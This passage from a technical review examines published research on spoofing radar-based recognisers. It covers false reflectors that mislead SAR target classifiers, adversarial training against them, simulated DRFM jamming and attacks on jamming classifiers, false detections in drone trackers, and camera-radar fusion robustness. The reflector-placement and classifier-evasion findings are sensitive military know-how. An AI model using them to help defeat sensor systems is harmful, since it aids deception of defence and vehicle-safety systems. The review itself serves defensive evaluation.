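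Errors in the shape of the object have received less attention. The French studies accepted them but did not vary them. In *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) randomly moved the corner points of a 3D model before simulating its SAR images and examined the effect on recognition. They used SLICY, an MSTAR target built from basic reflector shapes, which makes it easier to see what a network relies on. A recogniser that tolerates large errors in a vehicle's shape may also mistake a rough decoy for the vehicle.

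### Honest data and spoofed data

These tests used only recordings of real objects and ordinary backgrounds, so their scores do not measure how often a model would accept a false echo.

Better transfer can make a model easier to deceive. The corridor network learned to classify energy above the noise floor, at the speeds of a walking body, as a person. If a transmitter produced the same pattern in an empty corridor, the network would probably report a person. The calibration would not prevent this, because the clamp leaves every echo above the noise unchanged. The network trained on plain simulation might miss the false person, but only because it missed many real ones. The corridor network's input contains only signal strength, so phase errors in the false signal would show only if they changed the pattern in the map.

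Domain randomisation creates a related conflict. It trains a network to ignore differences in noise, background, resolution and brightness between simulation and reality, but some of the same differences could expose a spoofer. ADASCA removes half of a vehicle's brightest points while training the network to identify the class without them. This helps the network recognise a tank whose equipment differs from the 3D model. It could also lead the network to classify a decoy as a tank when the decoy reproduces only some of the tank's scattering centres, although none of these studies tested that. The recognisers must also assign every target to one of ten vehicle classes, with no option for "decoy" or "unknown", so they label even a poor imitation as a vehicle.

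ADASCA's adversarial training does not show that the network would withstand a planted reflector. It prepares the network for small changes spread over the pixels of an image, whereas a reflector adds a strong echo in one place. The 93.6 per cent in the tests with different grounds came from simulated images that Camus and colleagues had altered with adversarial attacks to imitate the difference between simulated and measured images. The attacks were not limited to changes that an opponent could produce on the ground.

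## False reflectors in radar images: attacks and defensive training

ADASCA's adversarial training made small changes to many pixels, as do most published attacks on target recognition in SAR images. An opponent on the ground cannot make such changes, but can alter the radar image by attaching metal reflectors to a vehicle or placing them beside it. Several groups have computed how such reflectors would affect a recogniser, and at least one has trained a network to resist them. These attacks are all meant to make the recogniser assign a real vehicle to the wrong class, and none creates the appearance of a vehicle on empty ground.

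### Why changing pixels is a poor model of the opponent

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* that an opponent would have to break into the radar system to alter pixels directly. An object on the ground also cannot brighten one pixel of a SAR image and darken its neighbour at will, because even a tiny reflector produces a bright spot with fainter sidelobes around it. The radar's bandwidth and flight path determine the shape of that spot.

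Many pixel attacks are fragile as well. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) compared several of these attacks with ones that add reflectors, using eight recognition networks. They then applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings. The fooling rate is the share of images that the network classifies correctly before the attack but not after it.

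| Attack | Fooling rate (%) | After a median filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to all pixels (PGD) | 42.4 | 3.1 |
| Smallest change that succeeds (DeepFool) | 96.1 | 4.4 |
| Changes smoothed over neighbouring pixels (SVA) | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| One added reflector | 53.7 | 40.1 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the attack developers most often use in adversarial training. The filter nearly eliminated PGD's effect but left most of the reflector's. Not all pixel attacks are this fragile. The one in the third row survived filtering, even though nobody could carry it out on the ground. The filter results are also optimistic for the defender, because none of the attacks took the filter into account.

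### The attributed scattering centre model

Physics narrows the opponent's choices to echoes that a real object could return. The usual description is the attributed scattering centre model, which dates from 1999 and treats a vehicle's echo as the sum of echoes from separate scattering centres. For radar frequency f and viewing angle φ, each centre contributes

E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f_c)^α · exp[−j4πf(x cos φ + y sin φ)/c] · sinc[2πfL sin(φ − φ̄)/c] · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

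where f_c is the radar's centre frequency and sinc(u) means sin(u)/u. The angle φ varies only over the short arc that the platform flies while it records one image. Seven parameters describe the scattering centre:

| Parameter | Meaning | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| A | Amplitude | Brightness of the spot |
| x, y | Position in distance and along the flight path | Location of the spot |
| α | Frequency dependence, which follows from the shape | Very small |
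| L | Length | Spreads the echo over several pixels |
| φ̄ | Orientation of a long scatterer | Angle from which it is bright |
| γ | Fading of a small scatterer as the angle changes | Very small |

The frequency exponent α is 1 for corners made of flat plates, 0.5 for a cylinder, 0 for a sphere and negative for waves diffracted at edges and tips. The exponent matters little in practice because the radar covers a narrow band. The MSTAR radar's sweep extends about 0.3 GHz either side of 9.6 GHz, so even with α = 1 the amplitude changes by only 3 per cent in each direction. Peng and colleagues found that changing α did not affect the fooling rate.

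Length and orientation have a much larger effect. The sinc factor falls to zero when sin(φ − φ̄) equals c/2fL. At 9.6 GHz, a reflector 1 m long therefore disappears when the radar is 0.9 degrees off from facing it squarely. A shorter reflector is visible over a wider range of angles.

With this model, an attacker can vary only a few numbers per reflector, compared with thousands for an arbitrary change to an image. In the notation of adversarial training, the permitted set Δ now contains only images of added reflectors whose parameters lie within fixed limits. This restriction makes the attack more realistic, but it may still be impossible to build and mount an object that produces the modeled echo.

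### One reflector against eight networks

Peng and colleagues (2022) searched for the reflector parameters that would most increase a network's classification loss. They tested the attack on 1,000 measured images from MSTAR, 100 for each vehicle class, all of which the eight networks had classified correctly. On average, the networks misclassified 53.7 per cent of the images with one added reflector, 77.1 per cent with two and 87.2 per cent with three. With a single reflector, the rate ranged from 39.5 per cent for MobileNetV2 to 67.3 per cent for AlexNet, both standard image-recognition networks.

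The attacker in this test had great advantages. The program had access to the network's parameters and the exact image, and it calculated a new reflector for every image. Reflectors designed against one network worked much less well on another, where the average fooling rate was 25.7 per cent even with three reflectors. In a smaller test with one reflector, long reflectors succeeded in 57.5 per cent of cases and compact ones in about 22 per cent, but long reflectors also depend more on knowing where the radar will be.

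Some of the computed reflectors could not work, because the search began with positions both on the vehicle and in its radar shadow, the dark area behind it that the waves do not reach. Ye and colleagues note that a reflector in the shadow would return hardly any signal. Their own attack keeps every reflector on the vehicle. They compared it with the 2022 version on nine networks, discarding any reflector that lay off the vehicle, and their attack succeeded considerably more often. The shadow problem therefore casts doubt on the figure of 53.7 per cent, but false reflectors remain a threat.

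Peng and colleagues make a less obvious simplification when they add the brightness of the reflector's image to that of the vehicle's image. They justify this by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but that linearity applies to the complex signal, before the processor discards the phase. Two equally strong echoes in one pixel can double the amplitude or cancel completely, depending on their phases, whereas adding brightness always doubles it. The difference is small where a reflector stands on dark ground but can be large on a vehicle's own bright points, so keeping the reflectors on the vehicle, which solves another problem, makes this one more important.

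### Training on false reflectors

Peng and colleagues then used their attack as a defence by adversarially training AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR images. The inner step of the training searched over reflectors instead of pixels. Every training image carried up to three false reflectors, chosen to mislead the network in its current state, and kept its correct label. A full search for each image would have taken too long, so during training they tried one set of reflectors for 20 steps. In the test attack, they tried 100 sets for up to 90 steps each, which takes up to 450 times as much computation.

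For comparison, the team trained a second copy of the network against PGD, the standard pixel attack. The table gives the share of images each network classified correctly.

| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Trained on reflectors (%) | Trained on pixel changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One false reflector | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two false reflectors | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
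| Three false reflectors | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| Pixel changes (PGD) | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training on images with added reflectors raised accuracy on such images by 38 to 45 points and lowered it on unaltered images by 0.7 points. The gain held when the attack used a much more thorough search than the one used in training, and it held for one, two or three reflectors. This is good evidence that the network learned something general about added reflectors.

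The defence made the network more vulnerable to pixel changes, reducing its accuracy against PGD from 41.9 to 13.4 per cent. Training on pixel changes worked well against PGD but did almost nothing against reflectors, so robustness to pixel attacks shows very little about robustness to planted objects. Losing resistance to pixel changes may be acceptable if no opponent can make them, but it also suggests that the network became more sensitive to other small disturbances. Peng and colleagues did not test a network trained on both.

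The defended network still failed on more than half of the images with three reflectors. Its confidence in its wrong answers fell only from 91.0 to 80.7 per cent in that test, so rejecting uncertain answers would not have caught most of the errors.

The results also assume that the false reflector is no brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle. Many recognisers scale each image by its brightest pixel, so a stronger reflector makes the whole vehicle look darker. In a test on 100 images with ordinary networks, allowing the reflector to exceed the vehicle's brightest point by half a decibel raised the average fooling rate from 46 to 69 per cent. The defence results do not cover this case. Scaling images by a fixed reference level should prevent the darkening, although the study did not try it.

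The loss on unaltered images may not stay small outside MSTAR's standard test. Learning to ignore added bright points, like ADASCA's deletion of bright points, might help the network recognise a tank with different equipment, but might also make it accept a rough decoy as a tank. The 2022 study tested neither possibility and tried the defence on only one of its eight networks.

### Attacks designed on synthetic images

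An opponent is unlikely to have the measured images used to train a military recogniser, but can simulate images of its own vehicles. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested how well attacks computed on simulated images work on measured ones. Using the matched pairs of synthetic and measured images in SAMPLE, they trained eleven networks on the measured images and gave the attacker a network trained only on the synthetic ones. The attacker computed a disturbance for each synthetic image, and the team added it to the measured image of the same vehicle from the same angle.

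The main test used pixel changes of up to 6 per cent of the brightness scale, so the results concern attack transfer more than physical attacks. The best of six attack methods succeeded in 79.5 per cent of cases on average when the attacker had measured images, and in 39.5 per cent when the attacker had only synthetic ones. The highest success rate of any method using only synthetic images was 42.5 per cent. Each method's success rate fell by between 41 and 52 per cent in relative terms. Random noise of the same size caused errors in less than 0.2 per cent of cases, so the synthetic images still gave the attacker much useful information.

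The sim-to-real gap thus hinders attackers as well as developers, but it does not reliably protect against attacks. The team modified the attacker's network, without using any measured images, so that the changes that misled it depended less on fine details of the synthetic data. This raised the simplest attack method's average success rate from 25.0 to 47.4 per cent, close to the 51.9 per cent it reached with measured images.

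Defenders can use the same procedure to test their own systems, as Peng and colleagues recommend. If a recogniser withstands attacks designed on synthetic images, though, the attacks may have transferred badly, so the result doesn't show that the recogniser is robust. In the main comparison, a defender who relied on synthetic images alone would have found only about half of the failures that the same method found with measured ones. A defender normally has both the network and its training images and can run the stronger test directly. Defenders can use the synthetic test to estimate how much an outsider could achieve without them, and to cover situations they have never recorded.

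Choosing the right synthetic model for such a test is harder than it seems. One would expect the attacker's network to be more useful if it also recognised measured images well. The 2024 study found that this was often wrong:

| Attacker's network, trained on synthetic images | Accuracy on measured images (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 25.0 |
| With random noise added to the images | 90.9 | 17.6 |
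| With parts of the network switched off at random | 81.1 | 20.9 |
| First stage of the team's modification | 77.4 | 36.2 |
| Both stages | 46.8 | 45.2 |

Adding noise closed most of the sim-to-real gap in recognition but made the attacks generated with the network less effective. The version that produced the best attacks recognised fewer than half of the measured images. A defender who chose a test network by its recognition score would therefore have picked the one whose attacks exposed the fewest weaknesses. Synthetic data good enough for training a recogniser may not be good enough for testing one, so they need to be checked separately for each use.

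Peng and colleagues also tried reflectors. They used synthetic data to design three per image, then added them to 100 measured images and tested four networks. The attack succeeded in 26 per cent of cases, and in 35 per cent after they modified the attacker's network. The 26 per cent is close to the 25.7 per cent that reflectors achieved in 2022, when the attacker had measured images but did not know the target network. The comparison is rough because the datasets and networks differ, but it suggests that not knowing the target network may hinder the attacker more than lacking measured images.

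Two features of the 2024 test limit how far its results apply to a real opponent. First, the team attacked the same measured images that the eleven networks had trained on, because SAMPLE is too small to set many aside. Second, every synthetic image had a measured counterpart taken from the same direction, so the attacker knew the exact viewing angle.

### Reflectors for an unknown viewing angle

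Someone who places reflectors on the ground usually cannot tell which direction the radar will look from. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker knows this direction. Its attack searches for one arrangement of reflectors that misleads the recogniser from as many directions as possible, whereas the 2022 attack computed a new reflector for every image.

The reflectors are metal corners made of three plates. Each returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees, so four facing different ways cover the full circle, with one fading as the next becomes visible when the radar moves round the vehicle. The program calculates each reflector's echo from fifteen possible paths (three with one bounce, six with two and six with three). It passes the signal through a simulated radar and image processor, then adds the resulting image to measured MSTAR images. The team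 optimised each arrangement on images about 10 degrees apart and tested it on the rest.

The table gives the average fooling rates for AConvNet, with the attacker knowing the network in every case.

| Knowledge of the viewing angle | Number of reflectors | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | up to 99.2 |
| Within 45 degrees | 1 | 47.3 |
| None | 3 | 40.7 |
| None | 4 | 69.1 |
| None | 8 | 82.2 |
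| None, random placement | 4 | 7.4 |

Uncertainty about the angle makes the attack harder but does not prevent it, and an opponent can compensate with more reflectors. The last row, the most useful for a defender, shows that four reflectors in random positions, with the same coverage of the circle, fooled the network in only 7.4 per cent of cases. The network could generally cope with unexpected bright points but failed on particular arrangements. Adding random reflectors to the training images would seldom produce those arrangements, so defensive training has to search for them, as Peng and colleagues did.

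An arrangement of false reflectors designed against AConvNet also fooled AlexNet in 76.9 per cent of cases. Arrangements designed against other networks were generally less effective when used against a different one, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool. Keeping the choice of network secret may therefore help defend against these attacks, but not reliably.

Lemeire and colleagues tested their attack on ordinary networks but not on one trained to resist reflectors, so their results leave open whether the 2022 defence would hold against an arrangement that works from many angles. They also scored each image separately. A radar that images a vehicle from several directions could compare the classifications and detect an arrangement that produces a different wrong class from each side. Whether this check is worthwhile would depend on how often the wrong classifications agree.

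The simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. These may matter, because recognisers became much more accurate when Camus and colleagues simulated the bounces between vehicle and ground. The simulation also ignores that a turret or hull could hide a reflector from some directions, which probably makes the attack look more effective than it would be. The team had to assume how bright the reflectors would appear, because the MSTAR images use an arbitrary scale. Like the 2022 study, *SAIPAS* appears to add brightness without accounting for phase.

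The attacker also faces practical problems. They need the radar's technical specifications and must place every reflector precisely. A reflector in the best position may block a sensor or a moving part. If some reflectors stand on the ground, the arrangement stops working when the vehicle drives away.

### What "physical" means in these studies

Papers on SAR often call an attack physical when its parameters describe a physical object, even if nobody has built one, which can be misleading. *SAR-PATT* (2024) reports an average fooling rate of up to 97.87 per cent "in the physical world" for three civilian vehicle types and six networks, but these results come from a ray-tracing simulator that changes the surface properties of three-dimensional vehicle models. In *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024) describe the earlier attacks based on scattering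 models as only "pseudo-physical", because those attacks apply the scattering physics to finished images and not to the process that forms them. *SAIPAS* partly addresses that criticism by simulating the radar signal and the image processing, but it still adds the result to a finished image.

All the reflector attacks described here were simulated. In 2022, Peng and colleagues left real-world validation to future work. Lemeire and colleagues state that no one has yet physically demonstrated an adversarial attack of this kind on SAR target recognition, and that the literature has no validated test with a radar in flight. Surfaces that change their reflection electronically might one day reproduce more complicated patterns, but Lemeire and colleagues describe that technology as still developing.

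The MSTAR vehicle images came from a real airborne radar, and the method *SAIPAS* uses to calculate the echo of a single corner reflector agrees closely with measured echoes. But no experiment has yet recorded the vehicle and the adversarial reflectors together. Such a recording would include the interference, hidden reflectors and placement errors that the simulations omit, and would test both the attack and the trained defence.

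## Attacks added to computed radar signals and recorded driving data

Research on spoofing with transmitted signals relies on software even more than research on false reflectors does. Many studies compute everything, including the radar's pulse, the target's echo and the jammer's reply. Others add false detections to a sensor's finished output, skipping the stages that a real spoofer's signal would have to pass through.

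### Computing the jammer's reply

A jamming classifier is a network that identifies the type of jamming in a received radar signal so that the radar can choose a countermeasure. Its training signals usually start from a model of digital radio frequency memory (DRFM), a device that stores and replays a radar's pulse. In *AWSPNet*, Jia, Xiao and colleagues (2025) first compute the pulse as it reaches the device, r(t). They model its reply as a sum of copies of r(t), each with its own strength, phase, delay and Doppler shift. Different delays produce false targets at different distances, and different Doppler shifts produce them at different speeds. The simulator then adds the echo of a real target and background noise. The test signals also contain clutter.

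Other types of jamming replay only pieces of the pulse. In interrupted sampling, the jammer records a short slice, transmits it and records the next one while the pulse is still arriving. The simulator reproduces this by multiplying r(t) by a function that switches between 0 and 1. Regular switching creates frequency-shifted copies, and in a chirp a frequency shift looks like a delay, so the radar detects several false targets. Calatrava and colleagues explain that changing the waveform from pulse to pulse prevents a jammer from replaying whole earlier pulses, but that countering interrupted sampling requires changes within the pulse.

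A third group, called pull-off jamming, disrupts the radar's tracking. The false echo starts on top of the real one, gradually moves away in distance or speed, and then disappears, leaving the radar without a target.

### What the network receives

Most radars that use long pulses apply pulse compression, which compares the received signal with the transmitted pulse and turns each long echo into a narrow peak. Jia and colleagues give their network the signal before compression, because compression also turns false targets into peaks that look like real ones. Each input is a grid of complex numbers covering 128 pulses, with 241 time samples per pulse.

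Fixed filters called wavelets split the grid into patterns of different sizes and orientations. An image-recognition network already trained on ordinary pictures condenses the result into 1,024 numbers. Averaging each number over a class's labelled examples gives that class's prototype, and a new signal gets the class of the nearest prototype. An operator can therefore add a new type of jamming with a few labelled examples.

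The table shows how accuracy depended on the noise in the training signals. At 10 decibels (dB) the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at −6 dB it has a quarter of the noise's power.

| Noise level of the training signals | Accuracy at −6 dB (%) | At −3 dB (%) | At 0 dB (%) | At 10 dB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB only | 52.4 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.9 |
| −6 dB only | 82.4 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 50.1 |
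| Mixed levels | 90.5 | 94.3 | 95.8 | 95.0 |

Three earlier methods also reached 99 per cent at 10 dB after training at that level, but scored between 14 and 39 per cent at −6 dB. A score near 100 per cent under the training conditions is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will perform under other conditions. More surprisingly, the network in the second row, which was trained on very noisy signals, got worse as the signals became clearer, evidently because it had learned the noise level along with the jamming.

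Mixing noise levels solved this problem. Another remedy is to adapt the network to new conditions. *Prototype Similarity-Weighted Subdomain Adaptation* (2026) reports over 90 per cent at −6 dB with this method, after initial training at 0 to 10 dB. But noise is the easiest difference to prepare for, because a developer knows it will vary and can simulate it with one setting.

### The same equations in training and testing

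Jia and colleagues made their test harder than most by changing the radar's frequency, bandwidth, pulse length and sampling rate between training and testing. They changed the jammer much less. The equations for each type of jamming stayed the same, and for interrupted sampling and pull-off jamming, the jammer's settings or their ranges did too.

This gives a network shortcuts that may not exist outside the simulator. In the training signals, a real target was a single point, while false-target jamming had three to nine points. In the test signals, real targets had one to three points and false-target jamming had four to ten. A network could often tell the two apart by counting echoes. At the training bandwidth of 40 MHz, however, a range cell is 3.75 m deep, so a 40 m airliner could return echoes from about ten cells and the network might mistake it for a row of false targets.

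The pull-off signals raise a similar doubt. With the training settings, 128 pulses last 0.64 milliseconds, and a false target dragged away at 600 m/s moves less than 0.4 m in that time. This is about a tenth of a range cell, so the gradual movement that defines range pull-off is hardly detectable. The network must recognise these signals by something else, perhaps the presence of a second echo.

The equations also describe a jammer with fewer flaws than a real one. In them, interrupted sampling switches on and off instantly, whereas real electronics take time to switch and may leak. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a DRFM device changes the signal's spectrum by digitising it, but they list no digital resolution among their simulation settings. Such flaws could give a defender an extra clue, or change the signal enough that the classifier no longer recognises it. Testing on signals generated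 with the training equations cannot show which effect is stronger.

Random splitting increases the overlap further. *Intelligent Recognition of Chirp Radar Deceptive Jamming Based on Multi-Pulse Information Fusion*, from 2021, describes 35,640 simulated signals covering ten types of jamming. For each noise level, the test set has 2,000 images chosen at random from 3,240, the training set has 1,100, and the validation set has 264. The three sets total 3,364 images, so either one of the numbers is wrong or some images appear in more than one set. Even without duplicates, a test signal will often differ only slightly in delay or strength from one in the training set.

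Four of the recent classifier studies considered here, including Jia and colleagues', still used only computed signals in both training and testing. Another of these, *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes one kind of noise jamming from two kinds of false-target jamming. Its network beat a support vector machine, a much older type of classifier, by only 1.41 per cent. The small margin suggests that the computed signals were easy to separate, so a high score on them would be weak evidence for the more complicated network.

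A radar can hinder a spoofer by changing its waveform unpredictably, but this also changes the appearance of the jammer's reply. After pulse compression, for example, a peak has a width of 2/B, where B is the bandwidth. Raising the bandwidth from 20 to 60 MHz narrows the peak from 100 to 33 nanoseconds, and a classifier trained on one width may fail on the other. In *Jamming Recognition Based on Adaptive Feature-Focusing Convolutional Neural Network*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) address this with a small network that chooses the scale of the analysis based on the waveform the radar has just sent. This is a sensible use of sensor physics, although they tested it only in simulation.

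A fixed list of classes is also a weakness when an opponent invents a new type of attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSCJC*, warn that some types of jamming may appear only in wartime. Some methods flag unknown types, and *Prototype Similarity-Weighted Subdomain Adaptation* reports an F1 score of 90 per cent for this task. The F1 score combines the share of unknown signals found with the share of alarms that are correct. Developers still have to choose the "unknown" types for such a test from those they already know.

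### Closer to measured jamming

Among these classifiers, the one in *Physics-Guided Variational Causal Intervention Network for Few-Shot Radar Jamming Recognition* (Xia, Lv and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training and testing on measured jamming. Xia and colleagues combine computed signals with signals from jammer emulation, and call the result semi-physical. The data cover seven types of jamming. They say that cost, secrecy and the difficulty of labelling keep real examples scarce.

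The network receives an image of how the signal's frequencies change over time, along with 13 physical measures of the signal. One of these measures describes the signal after mixing with a reference copy of the radar's chirp. The physical measures control how strongly the network responds to different features of the image. With five or ten labelled examples per type, the network outperformed several existing methods for small training sets. Emulated signals may contain faults that the equations omit, but only the faults of the emulator used.

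*Interpretable and Lightweight Dual-Branch Recognition of Compound Radar Jamming* (2026) reports 92.48 per cent accuracy on mixtures of jamming types. It also describes "cross-domain RF experiments", which may involve recorded signals. Recordings are easier to find for passive jamming, as in *Anti-Chaff Jamming Method of Radar Based on Real Dataset*. However, chaff is physical material that returns real echoes, so success against it is little evidence that a method would work against replayed pulses.

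Another approach is to record the target and compute only the jamming. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) uses 5,661 measured range profiles of five airliner types. A range profile shows how much energy returns from each distance along the aircraft. The program adds interrupted-sampling jamming in 20 settings and keeps one version without jamming. The network must identify the aircraft despite the false echoes, and a separate test uses jamming settings absent from training. Using measured profiles avoids the single-point targets that make a purely computed test too easy, but the jamming still follows the same equation in training and testing.

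Car-radar researchers have checked how well simulated interference matches recorded interference, though for ordinary interference between radars and not for spoofing. *Resource-efficient Deep Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* (2022) adds simulated interference to recordings from city streets and trains networks to remove it. The researchers also recorded one case of real interference, estimated its settings and simulated it again. The two signals were not identical, but the researchers could hardly tell them apart in the range-Doppler map. This supports training noise-removal networks on simulated interference, but is weaker support for training a spoofing detector, which may depend on small differences that are hard to see in the map. One visual comparison also cannot show how much interference varies between devices.

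### Deceiving the jamming classifier

An opponent can attack the classifier as well as the radar. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, studied small changes to a jamming signal that make a network misclassify it. The radar could then use an unsuitable countermeasure.

The researchers trained nine networks of different designs to recognise ten types of simulated jamming. All nine exceeded 98 per cent accuracy on unaltered signals. In the attack tests, each network in turn served as the attacker's model, and the other eight were targets unknown to the attacker. The altered signals fooled the targets in 67 per cent of cases on average, compared with 57 per cent for the best earlier method. High accuracy on simulated jamming therefore gave the networks little protection against deliberate changes.

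Attacks were somewhat less successful when the attacker and the victim used different families of network, with average success ranging from 43 to 77 per cent depending on the families. A defender may therefore reduce the risk by keeping the choice of network secret or combining several designs. Looking for a damaged radar signal might not help, because the changes did not weaken the false target's main peak and raised the background by less than the radar's usual detection threshold tolerates.

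The attack allowed for timing errors, phase errors and added noise, but these effects were also tested in simulation. Xing and colleagues say that real military data are too sensitive and classified to use. The attacker's model and the victim models also appear to have been trained on the same simulated dataset, which helps the attacker. In the work on SAR images, success fell by about half when attackers had only synthetic images and the victim models were trained on measured ones, and a similar drop could occur here. None of the nine networks had undergone adversarial training, so the 67 per cent applies only to undefended classifiers.

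### False detections in a drone tracker

A false echo matters more if it becomes part of a track, the radar's running estimate of where an object is and how it moves. *SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025) tested two methods of building tracks from detections that include false ones. Le and Le say they draw on drone-radar recordings from Hampton University, but their description of the experiments refers to simulated flights, with three moving objects and one stationary one, so the results are best treated as simulated.

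They changed the list of detections in three ways:

- **Drift** moves an object's detections gradually away from its true position.
- **Ghost** adds detections where there is no object.
- **Mirror** reflects a detection across a line, so that a position (x, y) becomes (2x₀ − x, y).

Both trackers first predict where an object should be, then consider only detections within a surrounding region called the gate. Global nearest neighbour (GNN) matches detections to tracks so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) uses every detection in the gate and weights each one by how likely it is to belong to the track:

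x̂ = Σ β_i · z_i, where β_i = p_i / Σ p_k

Here z_i is the position of detection i, p_i its likelihood and β_i its weight. If the true detection has a weight of 0.8 and a ghost 60 m away has a weight of 0.2, JPDA places the object 12 m from the true detection. GNN ignores the ghost if the true detection is nearer to the prediction, but places the object 60 m from the true detection if it selects the ghost.

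| Type of spoofing | Error with GNN (m) | Error with JPDA (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 77.10 | 75.29 |
| Ghost | 25.55 | 66.15 |
| Mirror | 77.10 | 75.38 |

Le and Le conclude that GNN handles ghosts better, which fits how the two methods work. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the published table omits the errors without spoofing and the variation between runs. The two trackers differ by less than 2 m under gradual drift, which is too little to support the paper's suggestion that JPDA handles it better.

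The identical GNN errors for drift and mirror are also hard to explain. Drift grows steadily, while a mirrored detection can jump hundreds of metres to the other side of the scene, so the errors are unlikely to agree to the centimetre if the tracker followed both. The tracker may have rejected the false detections in both tests, in which case 77 m could be largely its ordinary error, but that would mean adding ghosts made it more accurate. The paper also uses "GNN" for both global nearest neighbour and a graph neural network, which leaves some doubt about which method produced the results.

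*SpoofTrackBench* is more useful as a test design than as a measure of the harm spoofing does. It labels every false detection and gives both trackers the same attack. A more realistic version would start from the spoofer's signal, because a single transmitter cannot easily make an echo arrive from the mirrored direction.

### Disturbing either the camera or the radar

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate, and developers often expect it to protect a vehicle when one sensor fails. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on nuScenes, a public collection of matched camera, radar and laser-scanner recordings from real traffic. They disturbed one sensor at a time.

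They used five published models without retraining them. Two detect objects:

- RADIANT extracts features from the image and the radar points separately, then links those that seem to belong to the same object.
- CRN converts image features to an overhead map with the help of radar and combines the two there.

The other three estimate the distance of every pixel. RC-PDA and the model that Zhou and colleagues call Cam&mmWave learn which pixels each radar point belongs to, then combine the resulting distances with the image. DORN processes the radar and image data separately and joins them late.

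The team applied eight disturbances to the camera images. Three were ordinary blurs, which could represent dirt on the lens. Four imitated the motion blur caused by an acoustic attack, and one imitated an extra lens in front of the camera. In the radar data, the team changed the distances of points, deleted points or added false ones. It did not use the model's parameters or search for the most harmful change.

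The table shows how the strongest version of each disturbance changed the results. For the detectors, it gives the relative change in mean average precision (mAP), which is the average precision averaged over object types. Negative numbers are losses. For the other models, it gives the relative increase in mean distance error. Relative changes are more suitable than raw scores because several undisturbed scores differ between the camera and radar tests. CRN, for example, started at 0.473 in one and 0.575 in the other. The camera results list two versions of RC-PDA, and the table uses the more accurate one.

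| Strongest disturbance | RADIANT, mAP (%) | CRN, mAP (%) | RC-PDA, error (%) | Cam&mmWave, error (%) | DORN, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: Gaussian blur | −25 | −25 | +130 | +417 | +96 |
| Camera: median blur | −25 | −25 | +192 | +398 | +112 |
| Camera: bilateral blur | −21 | −21 | +139 | +185 | +75 |
| Camera: vertical motion | −25 | −25 | +175 | +412 | +333 |
| Camera: horizontal motion | −25 | −25 | +129 | +347 | +125 |
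| Camera: radial motion | −25 | −25 | +243 | +384 | +154 |
| Camera: rotation | −25 | −24 | +191 | +343 | +353 |
| Camera: extra lens | −26 | −23 | +111 | +280 | +76 |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | −4 | −8 | +21 | +13 | +17 |
| Radar: 70% of points missing | −3 | −3 | +4 | +3 | +2 |
| Radar: 50% more points, all false | −2 | −7 | +2 | +2 | +1 |

Every camera disturbance did far more harm than any radar disturbance. Even the mildest vertical motion blur reduced RADIANT's mAP by 20 per cent and CRN's by 14 per cent, and increased Cam&mmWave's error by 251 per cent. An intact radar therefore did not prevent large errors when the camera image was poor.

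The detectors' losses level off at about 25 per cent, whatever the type of disturbance. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues edited only the images from the front camera. The cars that recorded nuScenes carry six cameras, and the usual detection score covers objects all around the car. If the models lost nearly everything in the front view and nothing elsewhere, the overall losses would level off like this. The loss in the front view, which matters most for braking, could therefore be much greater than 25 per cent. Separate scores for the front view would show whether it is.

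### Do the models depend mainly on the camera?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' dependence on the camera, which provides dense, detailed images, while the radar provides only scattered points. The models also filter the radar points, give less weight to unreliable ones and often keep only those that match a possible object already found in the image.

The missing-point test is the best evidence for this explanation. With 70 per cent of the radar points removed, the detectors lost only about 3 per cent of their mAP, and distance errors rose by 2 to 4 per cent. But several radar points often come from the same car, so the remaining 30 per cent may have been enough to locate it. The study did not test the models with no radar points or with a blank image, which would show more directly how much each model depends on each sensor.

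Part of the difference may also come from the choice of disturbances. The strongest blur removes most of the detail from an image, whereas adding false points leaves every true radar point in place. There is no common scale for comparing an amount of blur with a number of false points. These camera disturbances were more harmful than these radar disturbances, but the results don't establish that cameras are always the more vulnerable sensor.

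If a model hardly uses its radar, spoofing the radar achieves little, but the radar cannot compensate for a spoofed camera. If the model uses the radar but filters out implausible points, a spoofer could try to make false points plausible enough to pass. The tests did not cover this. The smallest distance error was 50 per cent, which could move a point from 20 m to 30 m, and a filter may easily reject such a point. An error of 5 or 10 per cent might pass the filter and do more damage.

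The smallest ghost test supports this caution. Adding 10 per cent more points slightly raised the mAP of both detectors, from 0.380 to 0.386 for RADIANT and from 0.575 to 0.582 for CRN. False points are unlikely to provide useful information, so the improvement was probably due to chance. Differences of about 0.01 therefore seem to mean little here, and several of the radar effects are no larger.

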